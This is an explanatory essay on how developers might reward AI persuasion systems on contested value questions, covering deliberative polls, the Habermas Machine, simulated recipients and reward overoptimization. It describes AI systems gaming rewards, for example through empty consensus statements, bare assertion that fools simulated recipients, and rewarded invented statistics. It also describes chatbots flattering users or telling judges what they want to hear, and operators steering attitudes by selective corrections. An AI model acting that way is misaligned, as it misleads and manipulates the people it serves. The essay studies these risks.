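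Disclosure doesn't solve the problem that Mary's health plan raises. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The default was life-prolonging care on some forms and comfort care on others. The researchers told people about the default, either before they chose or afterwards with a chance to revise, but it still influenced their choices. Perhaps both default groups were content with their choices, or perhaps they didn't care enough to change a hypothetical form.

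A system could also prepare people for the disclosure by remarking during the conversation that every friend, newspaper and teacher chooses words for their effect. This is partly true, and it could make the disclosure seem unremarkable. Christman rules out reflection that someone has rigged to reach a particular result, but an evaluator still has to detect the rigging. The evaluator could, for example, ask recipients and a control group to judge the same description of a stranger's conversation with a manipulative chatbot. If 30% of the control group and 50% of the recipients find the chatbot's conduct acceptable, the system has made its recipients more tolerant of manipulation, and their approval of their own conversations should count for less.

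## Targets for value questions that have no agreed answer

Two people can agree on every fact about assisted dying, including how often doctors misjudge a patient's remaining time and how many patients feel pressure from relatives. They can still disagree about whether it should be legal, because one cares more about a patient's freedom and the other about protecting people who might feel like a burden. A reward for accurate belief can't favor either conclusion, because there is no answer that both would accept as correct. Calibration can't be scored either. A voter may be 70% sure that assisted dying should be legal, but no later event will show whether she was right.

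A value question with no agreed answer may still have a right one. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and in a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62% accepted or leaned toward that view. But realists disagree about which claims are true and have no test that would settle it, so a developer still can't base a reward on the right answers. If realists are right, well-informed people who follow a fair procedure can still reach a false conclusion, which limits how far a developer can trust any substitute for an answer key.

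Developers have at least four alternatives to rewarding attitude change. They can score only the factual parts of a question, score how well a person has thought about it, compare the person's change of mind with the change that balanced discussion produces, or reward statements that opposed groups accept. An annual wealth tax on the richest Americans is a good test case because people disagree about both its effects and its fairness.

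### Scoring only the facts

Some disputes about a wealth tax are factual, such as how much money it would raise and how many rich people would move their assets abroad. Others concern values, such as whether it is fair to tax savings from income that was already taxed. Training could reward a system for the accuracy of the recipient's beliefs about the factual questions and leave the value questions for the recipient to decide.

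This would still change people's attitudes, because attitudes rest partly on beliefs. A simplified version of a model that the psychologist Martin Fishbein proposed in the 1960s makes the connection explicit:

$$\text{support} = \sum_i w_i q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the recipient's credence that the tax would have consequence $i$, and $w_i$ is how much that consequence matters to him, with a minus sign if he thinks it is bad. Correcting a belief with a large weight moves his support a lot, and correcting one with a small weight hardly moves it.

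*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports an experiment that fits this model. Fact-checking studies often find that corrections change beliefs but barely affect attitudes, and the researchers suspected that the corrections had targeted beliefs that didn't matter much to people. They used language models to interview participants about issues the participants felt strongly about, and to identify a "focal belief" that each person described as central to their attitude. Participants then received a factual argument against their focal belief, a factual argument against another relevant belief that they hadn't mentioned, or a placebo. Both arguments weakened the beliefs they targeted, and the effects lasted at least a week, but arguing against the focal belief changed attitudes more and for longer.

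Someone who opposes the tax only because he thinks it would raise nothing ought to reconsider if it would raise a great deal, so scoring facts is not wrong just because it can change attitudes. But as in the wind-farm example, whoever chooses the facts can also choose which way the attitude changes. Suppose a voter gives a credence of 0.3 to each of two claims: that the tax would raise a large sum, and that many rich people would move their money abroad. The best evidence supports 0.6 for both. He gives the first claim a weight of +40 and the second −40.

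| Beliefs that the system corrects | Support for the tax | Fall in expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Revenue only | +12 | 0.09 |
| Money leaving only | −12 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0 | 0.18 |

Two operators could therefore push him in opposite directions while telling him only the truth, and both would earn the same reward. If a system corrects both beliefs, he is better informed but his support does not change.

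Asking recipients which beliefs matter to them, as the preprint did, takes some, but not all, of this power away from the operator. People tend to name beliefs that support what they already think, so correcting them will mostly weaken existing opinions. An operator who wants the tax could therefore talk only to its opponents, correcting their honest mistakes and leaving its supporters' mistakes uncorrected.

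Facts and values are also hard to separate. Whether a dying patient chose freely depends partly on what her relatives said to her and partly on how much pressure is compatible with a free choice. A system can also try to change how much weight people give to different values without changing their factual beliefs, for example by calling a tax "confiscation" in every message. An evaluator could measure these weights before and after the conversation, but would then have to decide which changes are acceptable. Some must be, since people sometimes learn from moral arguments.

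### Scoring how well someone has thought

An evaluator can assess how well a person has considered a question, rather than what she concludes. The simplest measure is the number of distinct reasons she can give for her own side and for the other. Joseph Cappella, Vincent Price and Lilach Nir introduced a version of this, called argument repertoire, in 2002. It takes little effort to use, and a language model could count the reasons, but a person can score well by reciting a memorized script of objections.

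A test in which real opponents judge how well someone states their case is harder to fake. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested one in 2011 and called it the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned the idea into a measurement in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They asked 600 people in the UK, 200 on each of three topics, for three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason passed if people who held the position it supported agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons written by their own side.

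About 54% of the reasons passed on Covid-19 vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism, and neither side of any dispute was clearly better at writing reasons that passed. A study of American voters, *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, likewise found that partisans could write convincing short statements as members of the other party. But Econlib describes a 1972 study in which supporters and opponents of the Vietnam War rejected more of the statements their opponents had written in imitation of them than of the statements their own side had written.

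The UK pass rates probably overstate how well people can state the opposing case. Before showing the reasons to raters, Brand and colleagues put them into the first person and removed sarcasm and insults. One writer had imagined a vaccine refuser as "one of those idiots" who expect to become magnetic. Someone who can't state the opposing case without sneering hasn't stated it acceptably, so a developer should leave the sneers in. The standard for passing was also low in places. Non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons from their own side, so vegans could pass with a reason that non-vegans neither agreed nor disagreed with. When the researchers required actual agreement, the vegans' pass rate fell from 71% to 32%.

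People who passed the test tended to have a kinder view of their opponents, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the criterion for passing. On veganism, when passing required actual agreement, 70% of those who passed and 44% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral. When passing was based on the comparison with real reasons, the figures were 58% and 56%. Brand and colleagues also note that the test measures mimicry. It can't show whether a person has weighed the reasons she recites.

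Practising for the test is also not neutral between the two sides. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 participants, mostly students, argue either for their own view of a divisive policy or for the opposite one, with rewards for arguing well and seeming sincere. Those who argued the opposite side moved toward it or toward the middle, by 0.91 standard deviations if they wrote a statement and 0.51 if they debated someone in a chat. Some of this movement remained two to six weeks later. Only 52 people were in the writing groups, and the researchers didn't assign people to writing or debating at random, so the difference between the two figures is weak evidence that writing has the larger effect. The movement itself is a bigger concern for a training target, because an operator who wants a wealth tax could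 offer the exercise only to people who oppose it and describe this as teaching them to understand the other side.

### Consistency between values and preferences

A third way to score someone's thinking is to check whether her policy preferences fit her values and beliefs. The Deliberative Reason Index does this for a group. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, used it to study 19 forums in which people, mostly ordinary citizens, met to discuss a public question. Participants first sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". These are the considerations. They then rank a handful of policy options. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how strongly the two agree on the considerations (the correlation $r_c$) and how strongly they agree on the options ($r_p$). The pair's inconsistency is its distance from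 the line where the two are equal:

$$d = \frac{\lvert r_c - r_p \rvert}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Three pairs of voters show what this does and doesn't reward on the wealth tax:

| Pair | $r_c$ | $r_p$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share most considerations, back opposite policies | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.71 |
| Differ on considerations, and differ as much on policy | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Think alike about everything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

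The first pair has an inconsistency to resolve, since two people with nearly the same concerns want opposite policies. The second pair disagrees as sharply about policy as about the considerations, so each person can understand the reasons for the other's view, and the index counts the pair as perfectly consistent. Smaller distances across all the pairs give a higher index, which is 1 for perfect consistency and about 0 for random answers.

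In one forum, a citizens' jury considered a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Jurors arrived agreeing a fair amount about what mattered but little about what to do with the road. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this mismatch to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. The group's index rose from −0.07 to 0.49 during the proceedings. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and the largest improvements came where groups had first spent time building trust and agreeing on rules for their discussion.

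Shared indoctrination can raise the index just as shared reasoning can. If a persuader gives everyone the same values and the same policy, every pair matches the third row of the table. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that conformity in both values and policy would raise the index, as would unthinking adoption of an expert's framework. They have good reasons to think that neither explains their results. Participants answered in private, for instance, and pairs who went on disagreeing also became more consistent. The researchers also think a single framework is unlikely to take over where people hear diverse perspectives. A chatbot that explains the wealth tax to a million people in the same terms removes that protection, so the index is much less safe as a training target than as a way to study forums.

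A developer might try to score the quality of arguments instead of how much they change people's attitudes. Debate is the obvious way to do this, but most debate experiments have used questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions, after measuring which side each language model favored. Given a choice, the models tended to defend whatever the judge seemed likely to believe, even when this conflicted with their own earlier answers. They were more persuasive when defending the side they had favored, but their arguments for the other side won more of the direct comparisons of quality. The second speaker also had an advantage in debates where the models took turns. Rewarding wins would therefore train models to behave differently than rewarding good arguments would, and without a right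 answer to check against, nobody can say which reward is better.

### Matching the effect of balanced discussion

People also change their minds when they discuss a question with those who disagree, and many would call that a good way to do so. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, create these conditions. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The average change estimates how public opinion would change if people had time to look into the issue.

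In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared these changes with those that chatbots produce. They took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, including one for an annual wealth tax on the richest taxpayers. They then recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, and the rest talked to it about travel. Nobody told the chatbots to persuade anyone. The policy conversations lasted about 10 minutes.

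Across proposals, the average shift after a conversation tended to be in the same direction as the shift in the deliberative poll. The association was statistically significant for proposals on US policy ($p = 0.02$) and for proposals on how chatbots should behave ($p = 0.01$). The group that talked about travel showed no such association, so taking a survey twice or using a chatbot for ten minutes can't explain it. The six chatbots had similar influence, although participants rated some as far more accurate and enjoyable than others.

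On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but did not change significantly after the chatbot conversations (+0.03). Deliberation also brought opinions closer together, while opinions became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that chatbots tell users what they want to hear more than a room of strangers would.

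Two chatbots can produce the same average shift in support while affecting different people. Suppose a deliberative poll lowered average support for the wealth tax from 6.0 to 5.6. One chatbot could match that shift by teaching everyone about a drawback, lowering each person's support by about 0.4. Another could leave supporters where they were and lower support by 0.8 among the half of participants who already had doubts. A reward for matching the average would be the same for both.

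The benchmark also assumes that the shifts in a deliberative poll are a proper standard. This has some merit, since participants usually learn more about the issue and hear from people unlike themselves. But Niemeyer and colleagues warn that opinion change is a poor sign of good deliberation, because groups can also drift toward an extreme just by talking among themselves. Hewitt and colleagues admit that someone has to write the briefing and pick the experts, and that no choice is completely free of bias. They also point out that a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than the poll did and get a lower score as a result. A skeptic could add that chatbots and briefing materials draw on much the same expert opinion, so we should expect some agreement between them even if neither is a good guide.

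The results also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll. New polls are slow and expensive, but simulated citizens may not be a reliable substitute for people. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), people and simulated personas received the same balanced briefing, and the personas run on GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people on questions about outgroups.

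Hewitt and colleagues rightly say that developers should not optimize for the benchmark. A chatbot trained on it would learn which way opinion moved in the poll on each proposal, then push people that way by any means that worked. This would still be training for attitude change, with the direction taken from the poll. The comparison is more useful for spotting possible problems. If a company's chatbot moved people toward lower corporate taxes when deliberation had moved them the other way, somebody ought to find out why.

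### Statements that both sides accept

The last substitute rewards a system for words that people on opposite sides can endorse. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who has written about how communication leads to mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

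1. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32, that try to express common ground.
3. A reward model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winner or a few of the top drafts.
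5. Members vote, write criticisms of the winning statement, and go through the process again with revised drafts.

Steps 2 to 4 closely resemble the best-of-12 procedure in the Levers study, except that the Habermas Machine is designed to pick the draft a whole group would endorse, rather than the one that would change one person's view the most. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what mattered, they found that this simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements.

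Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, though the margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements. Groups also ended less divided than they began. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised statements gave minority views extra weight.

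The result depends a good deal on how the system adds up people's reactions. Suppose a group has six supporters and four opponents of a wealth tax, and a reward model predicts how far each side would agree with three statements, from 0 to 100:

| Statement | Supporters | Opponents | Group average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce the tax | 90 | 30 | 66 | 30 |
| Raise the existing tax on large inheritances instead | 60 | 62 | 61 | 60 |
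| Everyone should pay a fair share | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The third statement wins on either measure, even though it doesn't recommend any action. Writing an empty statement like this is the easiest way to game agreement. If a developer bans statements that avoid the question, the tax wins on the group average and the compromise wins on the lower score. The Habermas Machine counts rankings instead of adding up scores, partly because people could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. With rankings, the tax would win even against the empty statement, because six of the ten people put it first. In the Habermas Machine experiments, every draft was an attempt at common ground, so the choice of rule probably mattered less than it does in this example.

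Agreement may reflect only compromise. The inheritance tax in the second row might be a better policy than the wealth tax, or everyone might just dislike it equally. People can also agree because they share a mistake. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. It is therefore not designed to correct the group if all ten members wrongly believe that the tax would raise nothing.

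Participants' opinions converged, and on certain topics people in different groups shifted the same way. This is the strongest evidence that something more than compromise happened, because compromise would explain why people accept a statement they only half like, but not why their own views changed. Participants had written criticisms and read a careful summary of what others thought, so they may have learned from one another. They may also have given way to a fluent statement that seemed to have everyone's support. The results described here don't distinguish between these explanations.

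Habermas's own theory may not support the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas treats consensus as closer to something people must already share before a proper discussion can begin, not as the goal toward which discussion should be steered. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) proposes a different aim, called meta-consensus. In Niemeyer's later work on the forums, this means agreement about which considerations matter, even when people still want different policies.

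Meta-consensus could be a better basis for rewarding a chatbot that discusses the wealth tax. The chatbot would be rewarded when supporters and opponents both accept its description of what they disagree about. For example, two people might discover that they both want the rich to pay more but disagree about whether the rich would move their money abroad. That is useful to know, and it commits neither of them to a policy. An empty description would be easier to catch, because an evaluator could ask a third person to predict from it how each side would answer further questions. Nobody seems to have trained a persuasive system this way.

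Newer systems mostly try to involve more people. Participants in the Habermas Machine have to read, write and come back for another round, which limits how many will take part. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore gives each person an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf. This saves time, but the people represented might not accept what their representatives agree on. Pol.is, an older platform, has people vote on one another's short statements and groups those who vote alike, so it shows where opinions divide without trying to write one statement for everyone.

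### Agreeing on a procedure without agreeing on the answer

Each of these substitutes involves a political judgment, so developers would be wrong to call any of them neutral. Someone must decide which facts about the wealth tax to score, whose agreement makes a statement of the opposing case acceptable, who writes the briefing for a deliberative poll, and whether a minority's objection can block a majority. Palomo Hernández, whose work is also summarized in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that optimization targets, training data and methods of combining opinions all reflect a view of what deliberation is for.

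Defenders of procedural standards can accept all of this and reply that people who will never agree about a tax can often agree on a fair way to discuss it. Opponents in a lawsuit accept the same rules of evidence, and rival parties accept the same method of counting votes. Hewitt and colleagues rely on this when they propose deliberative polls as a standard. Their benchmark requires agreement only that the process that sets the standard is legitimate, not on the direction in which a chatbot should move people.

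Some evidence suggests this can work where the stakes are high. Tessler and colleagues describe how the US changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old rules were based on time on the waiting list and expected years of life gained, and people objected that this was unfair to the elderly and ignored medical urgency. After public consultations and many rounds of feedback, a new formula weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups both praised it. Patients' interests really did conflict, since someone near the top of the old list could have lost a place under the new one. The process took 20 years, which is far too slow for choosing a chatbot's reward.

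The reply is weaker when people can guess how a procedure will turn out. If deliberative polls usually moved opinion toward higher taxes on the rich, opponents of a wealth tax would have good reason to reject them as a standard, even if the briefing looked balanced. Some people reject the procedure itself. A person who believes assisted dying is a grave wrong may not care what a random sample of citizens concludes after a weekend of discussion, and if moral realists are right, he could be correct. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that their standard comes from Western liberal democracy and that other traditions may not share its idea of good influence.

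A developer can strengthen the reply by settling the procedure before anyone knows the result. Supporters and opponents of the tax could jointly choose which facts to score, who writes the briefing and how to combine votes, and the developer could publish these choices before training starts. Both sides would then have accepted the standard while either could still lose by it. This would be slow and probably fail on the most bitter questions. On those, an operator could still reward accurate beliefs about the facts both sides agree are relevant, and give the system no reward for moving anyone's opinion on the rest.

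## Training on simulated people and combining several targets

All five alternatives are harder to measure than attitude change. Each requires more than a few survey questions, and some of the measurements can't be taken until weeks after the conversation.

Training requires many of these measurements. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small persuader on 1,800 scenarios, going through them twice with four conversations per scenario each time, for a total of 14,400 conversations. At nine minutes each, the average in the Levers study, these conversations would take human recipients 2,160 hours, not counting follow-up surveys. The researchers had a language model play the recipient instead.

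A developer who can't afford human participants can use a reward model or a simulated recipient, which takes part in the conversation and then answers the evaluator's questions. Band and colleagues' surrogate reader and Liang and colleagues' simulated outcomes are variations on this idea. In each case, training raises a score that a model produces. Whether people's scores also rise depends on how closely the model matches people.

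### How closely simulated recipients match people

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with American adults about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement after every message. The researchers grouped 84 of them by how their ratings changed over the conversation. The ratings of 44 people hardly changed, while those of the other 40 changed a lot early on and then moved partly back.

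The researchers also built three simulated recipients. The first is a language model told to play a person with a given starting belief, which is how most studies do it. The second is the same, with a map of related beliefs added to its instructions. The third stores its beliefs outside the language model, in a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probabilities. It handles each message in three steps:

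1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and rates which beliefs each one bears on, and how strongly.
2. A fixed formula adjusts the probabilities.
3. The language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

Moore and colleagues tested how easily the simulated recipients could be swayed by using a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". It moved the first two recipients 8 and 10 points further, on a 100-point scale, than GPT-5's arguments did. On whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5 moved the first recipient by less than a point, while the repeated sentence moved it by 89 points. Ranked against five leading models, this persuader came second with the first recipient, first with the second, and last with the Bayesian network.

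A system trained against either of the first two recipients could therefore learn to stop giving reasons. Moore and colleagues didn't try the repeated sentence on people, but it would be very surprising if people found it more convincing than GPT-5.

The evidence that the Bayesian network resembles people is weaker. GPT-5.4 rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real ones and about 65 for the other two simulations, but this is one language model's rating of another's output. The researchers also tested how well each simulation predicted individual people's final beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for each of the others. Predicting from the answers of a real person with similar starting beliefs gave a slightly larger error, 0.151, probably because one person's answers are a noisy predictor of another's. Moore and colleagues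 treat this as a pilot result because it covers only one proposition and 76 people.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, give the simulation an explicit rule for changing its mind. One such rule, which the economist David Grether proposed, is easiest to write in odds. If $q_0$ is the starting credence, $q$ is the final one, and the evidence is $L$ times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, then

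$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\right)^{\alpha} L^{\,\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.2 and hears evidence with $L = 8$. Under Bayes' rule, her belief rises to 0.67. If she underreacts to the evidence ($\beta = 0.5$), it rises only to 0.41, and if she gives her starting belief too little weight ($\alpha = 0.5$), it rises to 0.80.

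Large models could follow rules like this from a prompt, but small ones could not do so consistently. Training the small models to match the formulas cut their average error by 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range. That improvement is useful only if the formulas describe people. To check this, Cheng and colleagues used records of 56,623 cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each court session from its verdicts, then gave the estimates to language models. The stronger models matched the real verdicts about 4.7% to 9.1% more often than when the prompt only described a character to play. Fitting the parameters to a session's own verdicts probably helped the models match them, and a historical court is quite different from a chat about wind farms.

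Both studies test how beliefs change. A simulated recipient could predict those changes accurately and still be useless for the other targets, which depend on whether people remember an explanation, can apply it to a new problem, or resent how someone influenced them. The simulated students illustrate this risk, since they gained about as much from copying a solution as from working it out.

### What persuaders learn from arguing with models

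Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward) makes models better at persuading other models. Liu and colleagues trained a persuader that learned to ask about the recipient's concerns first. About 80% of its opening messages contained an open question, and concrete plans and requests for a decision came later, although its instructions did not specify this order. Its success depended on the recipient. It won full agreement in 52% of conversations with the model it had trained against, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Against all three recipients, it did better than every untrained persuader in the comparison.

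Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, found less reliable transfer. They trained small persuaders against a Qwen 2.5 model and measured how far each moved the recipient's agreement, in percentage points. One version also received forecasts of the recipient's likely objections and how firmly it held them. These are averages over three sets of topics for the persuader built on a small Qwen model:

| Persuader | Qwen 2.5 (used in training) | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 |
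|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| The same, with forecasts of objections | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the Qwen persuader worse at persuading Phi-4, though a persuader built on Llama improved with all three recipients. The Qwen persuader also grew repetitive late in training, and in conversations longer than those it had trained on, its effect leveled off and then shrank. The version with forecasts stayed varied, and its effect kept growing. It used common ground and concessions more than the untrained model did, and used emotional appeals less.

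The choice of recipient can affect how persuasive a model is more than training does. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), an untrained persuader moved a Llama recipient by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale and a Mistral recipient by 1.34. Training the persuader against the Llama recipient raised these figures to 0.38 and 1.67. Training against varied recipients also seems to help. Persuaders that Cheng, Shen and colleagues trained against recipients with a mixture of belief-updating rules changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than persuaders trained only against Bayesian recipients.

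None of these four studies tested its trained persuader on people. Han and colleagues had experts judge the simulated recipient's final attitude from 100 transcripts, and the experts agreed with the recipient's own rating 78% of the time. Cheng and You had 45 people review how a simulated recipient changed its mind in 149 transcripts. These checks suggest that the simulated reactions make sense to readers, a much lower standard than predicting how those readers would react. Cheng and You also cite a 2024 finding that models' scores for persuasiveness correlated poorly with human judgments.

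Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot is still the best evidence that training on simulated people can benefit real people, but its subject was unusually easy to simulate.

### How selection turns errors into gains

Even a good simulation makes errors, and choosing the highest-scoring message favors messages whose errors are in the right direction. Suppose a message has true value $X$ and the reward model gives it a score of $X + Z$, where $Z$ is an independent error. Both follow a bell curve with an average of zero. Then the expected true value of a message with score $x$ is

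$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=x] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\;x.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the score is error on average, because $X$ and $Z$ are then interchangeable. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 12 drafts has an expected score of 2.30, of which 1.15 is true value and 1.15 is error. With a perfect reward model, the chosen draft would have an expected true value of 1.63.

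In this model, harder selection always helps, just less than the scores suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that the true value can also fall. They measured how hard a system selects by its divergence, which is how far the messages it sends differ statistically from those it would send without selection. For the best of $n$ drafts, this has an exact formula. Let $u$ be a draft's rank among all possible drafts, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Selection makes rank $u$ more likely by a factor of $nu^{n-1}$, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

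$$\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The two settings in the Levers study, 12 and 20 drafts, give 1.57 and 2.05 nats.

The true value can fall if the example also includes drafts that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains, say, an impressive but invented statistic, and that such a draft always gets the top score but has a true value of −2.

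| Drafts | Divergence (nats) | True gain without flawed drafts | Chance that a flawed draft wins (%) | True gain with flawed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.15 | 11 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 18 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.77 | 63 | −0.62 |

In this table, the system does best with around 12 drafts, and with 100 it does worse than a system that sends its first draft. The reward model's scores rise with each increase in the number of drafts, so a developer who looked only at those scores would keep adding drafts.

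Human ratings were too expensive for an experiment on this scale, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model to define the true value and trained smaller ones to imitate it. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the true value under best-of-$n$ selection followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model (and have nothing to do with Grether's). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers settled on the formula using up to 1,000 drafts, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000. For reinforcement learning, $\ln d$ replaces the second $d$. Reinforcement learning also uses up far more divergence for the same improvement, so the two methods' figures aren't comparable.

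Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one Band and colleagues used, did no better than stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Training directly on people's preferences, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the decline either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that much the same curve fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for the true value.

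Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. If $M$ is the number of comparisons between replies in the training data, $K$ the divergence allowed, $\sigma$ the spread of true values and $p$ the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt, then

$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

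Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the amount of data, extra optimization can't raise this limit and may do harm. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model defined the true value, performance grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would improve it by only about 12%.

This is fairly encouraging for targets that are expensive to measure. If the law held for people, a developer with 2,000 comparisons from monthly follow-ups would face a limit only about 16% lower than a developer with 50,000 immediate ratings. But Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Both studies also treated a single model's judgments as the correct answers. People disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers, so human data will probably support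 less optimization than these results suggest.

### Adding the scores together

Since each target has its own weaknesses, a developer might try to use all five. The simplest way is to add up the scores, with a weight for each. Suppose three messages about a wind farm get these scores out of 100, and the weights are equal:

| Message | Accuracy | Calibration | Understanding | Robustness | Approval | Average |
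|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charming | 30 | 60 | 60 | 65 | 95 | 62 |
| Balanced | 65 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 61 |
| Dense | 90 | 75 | 40 | 55 | 35 | 59 |

The charming message has the highest average because people like it enough to make up for its low accuracy score, even though it leaves them with much less accurate beliefs than the balanced message does. Doubling the weight on accuracy lowers the charming message's average to 57. The dense message then wins with 64, although few people understand it and even fewer are glad to have read it.

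Liu and colleagues' persuader offers some experimental evidence on weights, although both of its rewards were for persuading. One depended mostly on whether the recipient agreed in the end. The other, with weight $\lambda$, rewarded each rise in the recipient's openness along the way, measured by the probability that the recipient model would answer yes to three questions. At the same point in training, the rate of full agreement was 21.7% with $\lambda = 0$, 52.5% with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 25.0% with $\lambda = 1$. Even the best version with $\lambda = 1$ reached only 30.0%. It had learned to make recipients receptive without getting a decision, and it left them just as favorable as the version with $\lambda = 0.5$ did.

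There was only one run for each weight, so the exact figures could easily change. Liu and colleagues also report that the reward during training can't be used to choose $\lambda$. A developer who combines five targets has to choose four such weights, and would need a measure other than the training reward to do it.

### What minimum thresholds cost

Setting a threshold for each target prevents a high score on one from offsetting a low score on another. If every message must score at least 50 on every target, the charming message fails on accuracy, the dense one fails on understanding and approval, and only the balanced message passes. When several messages pass, the developer can choose among them by whichever score matters most.

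Thresholds are less dependable when the scores are noisy. Suppose the threshold is 50 on each of five targets, a message's true score is 55 on all of them, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 10. The message passes any one threshold 69% of the time but all five only 16% of the time. Bad messages can also pass by luck. A message with a true accuracy score of 40 passes that threshold 16% of the time, and if the system writes 12 such drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. Raising the threshold keeps out more bad messages but also rejects more good ones.

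Thresholds also provide little information about how to improve. If every draft fails, they all earn the same reward, even if some came closer to passing. Once a message passes, making it more accurate earns no extra reward, so training tends to produce messages with accuracy just above the threshold. A penalty that grows with the shortfall rewards the closer drafts more, but unless it is very large, high approval can again make up for low accuracy.

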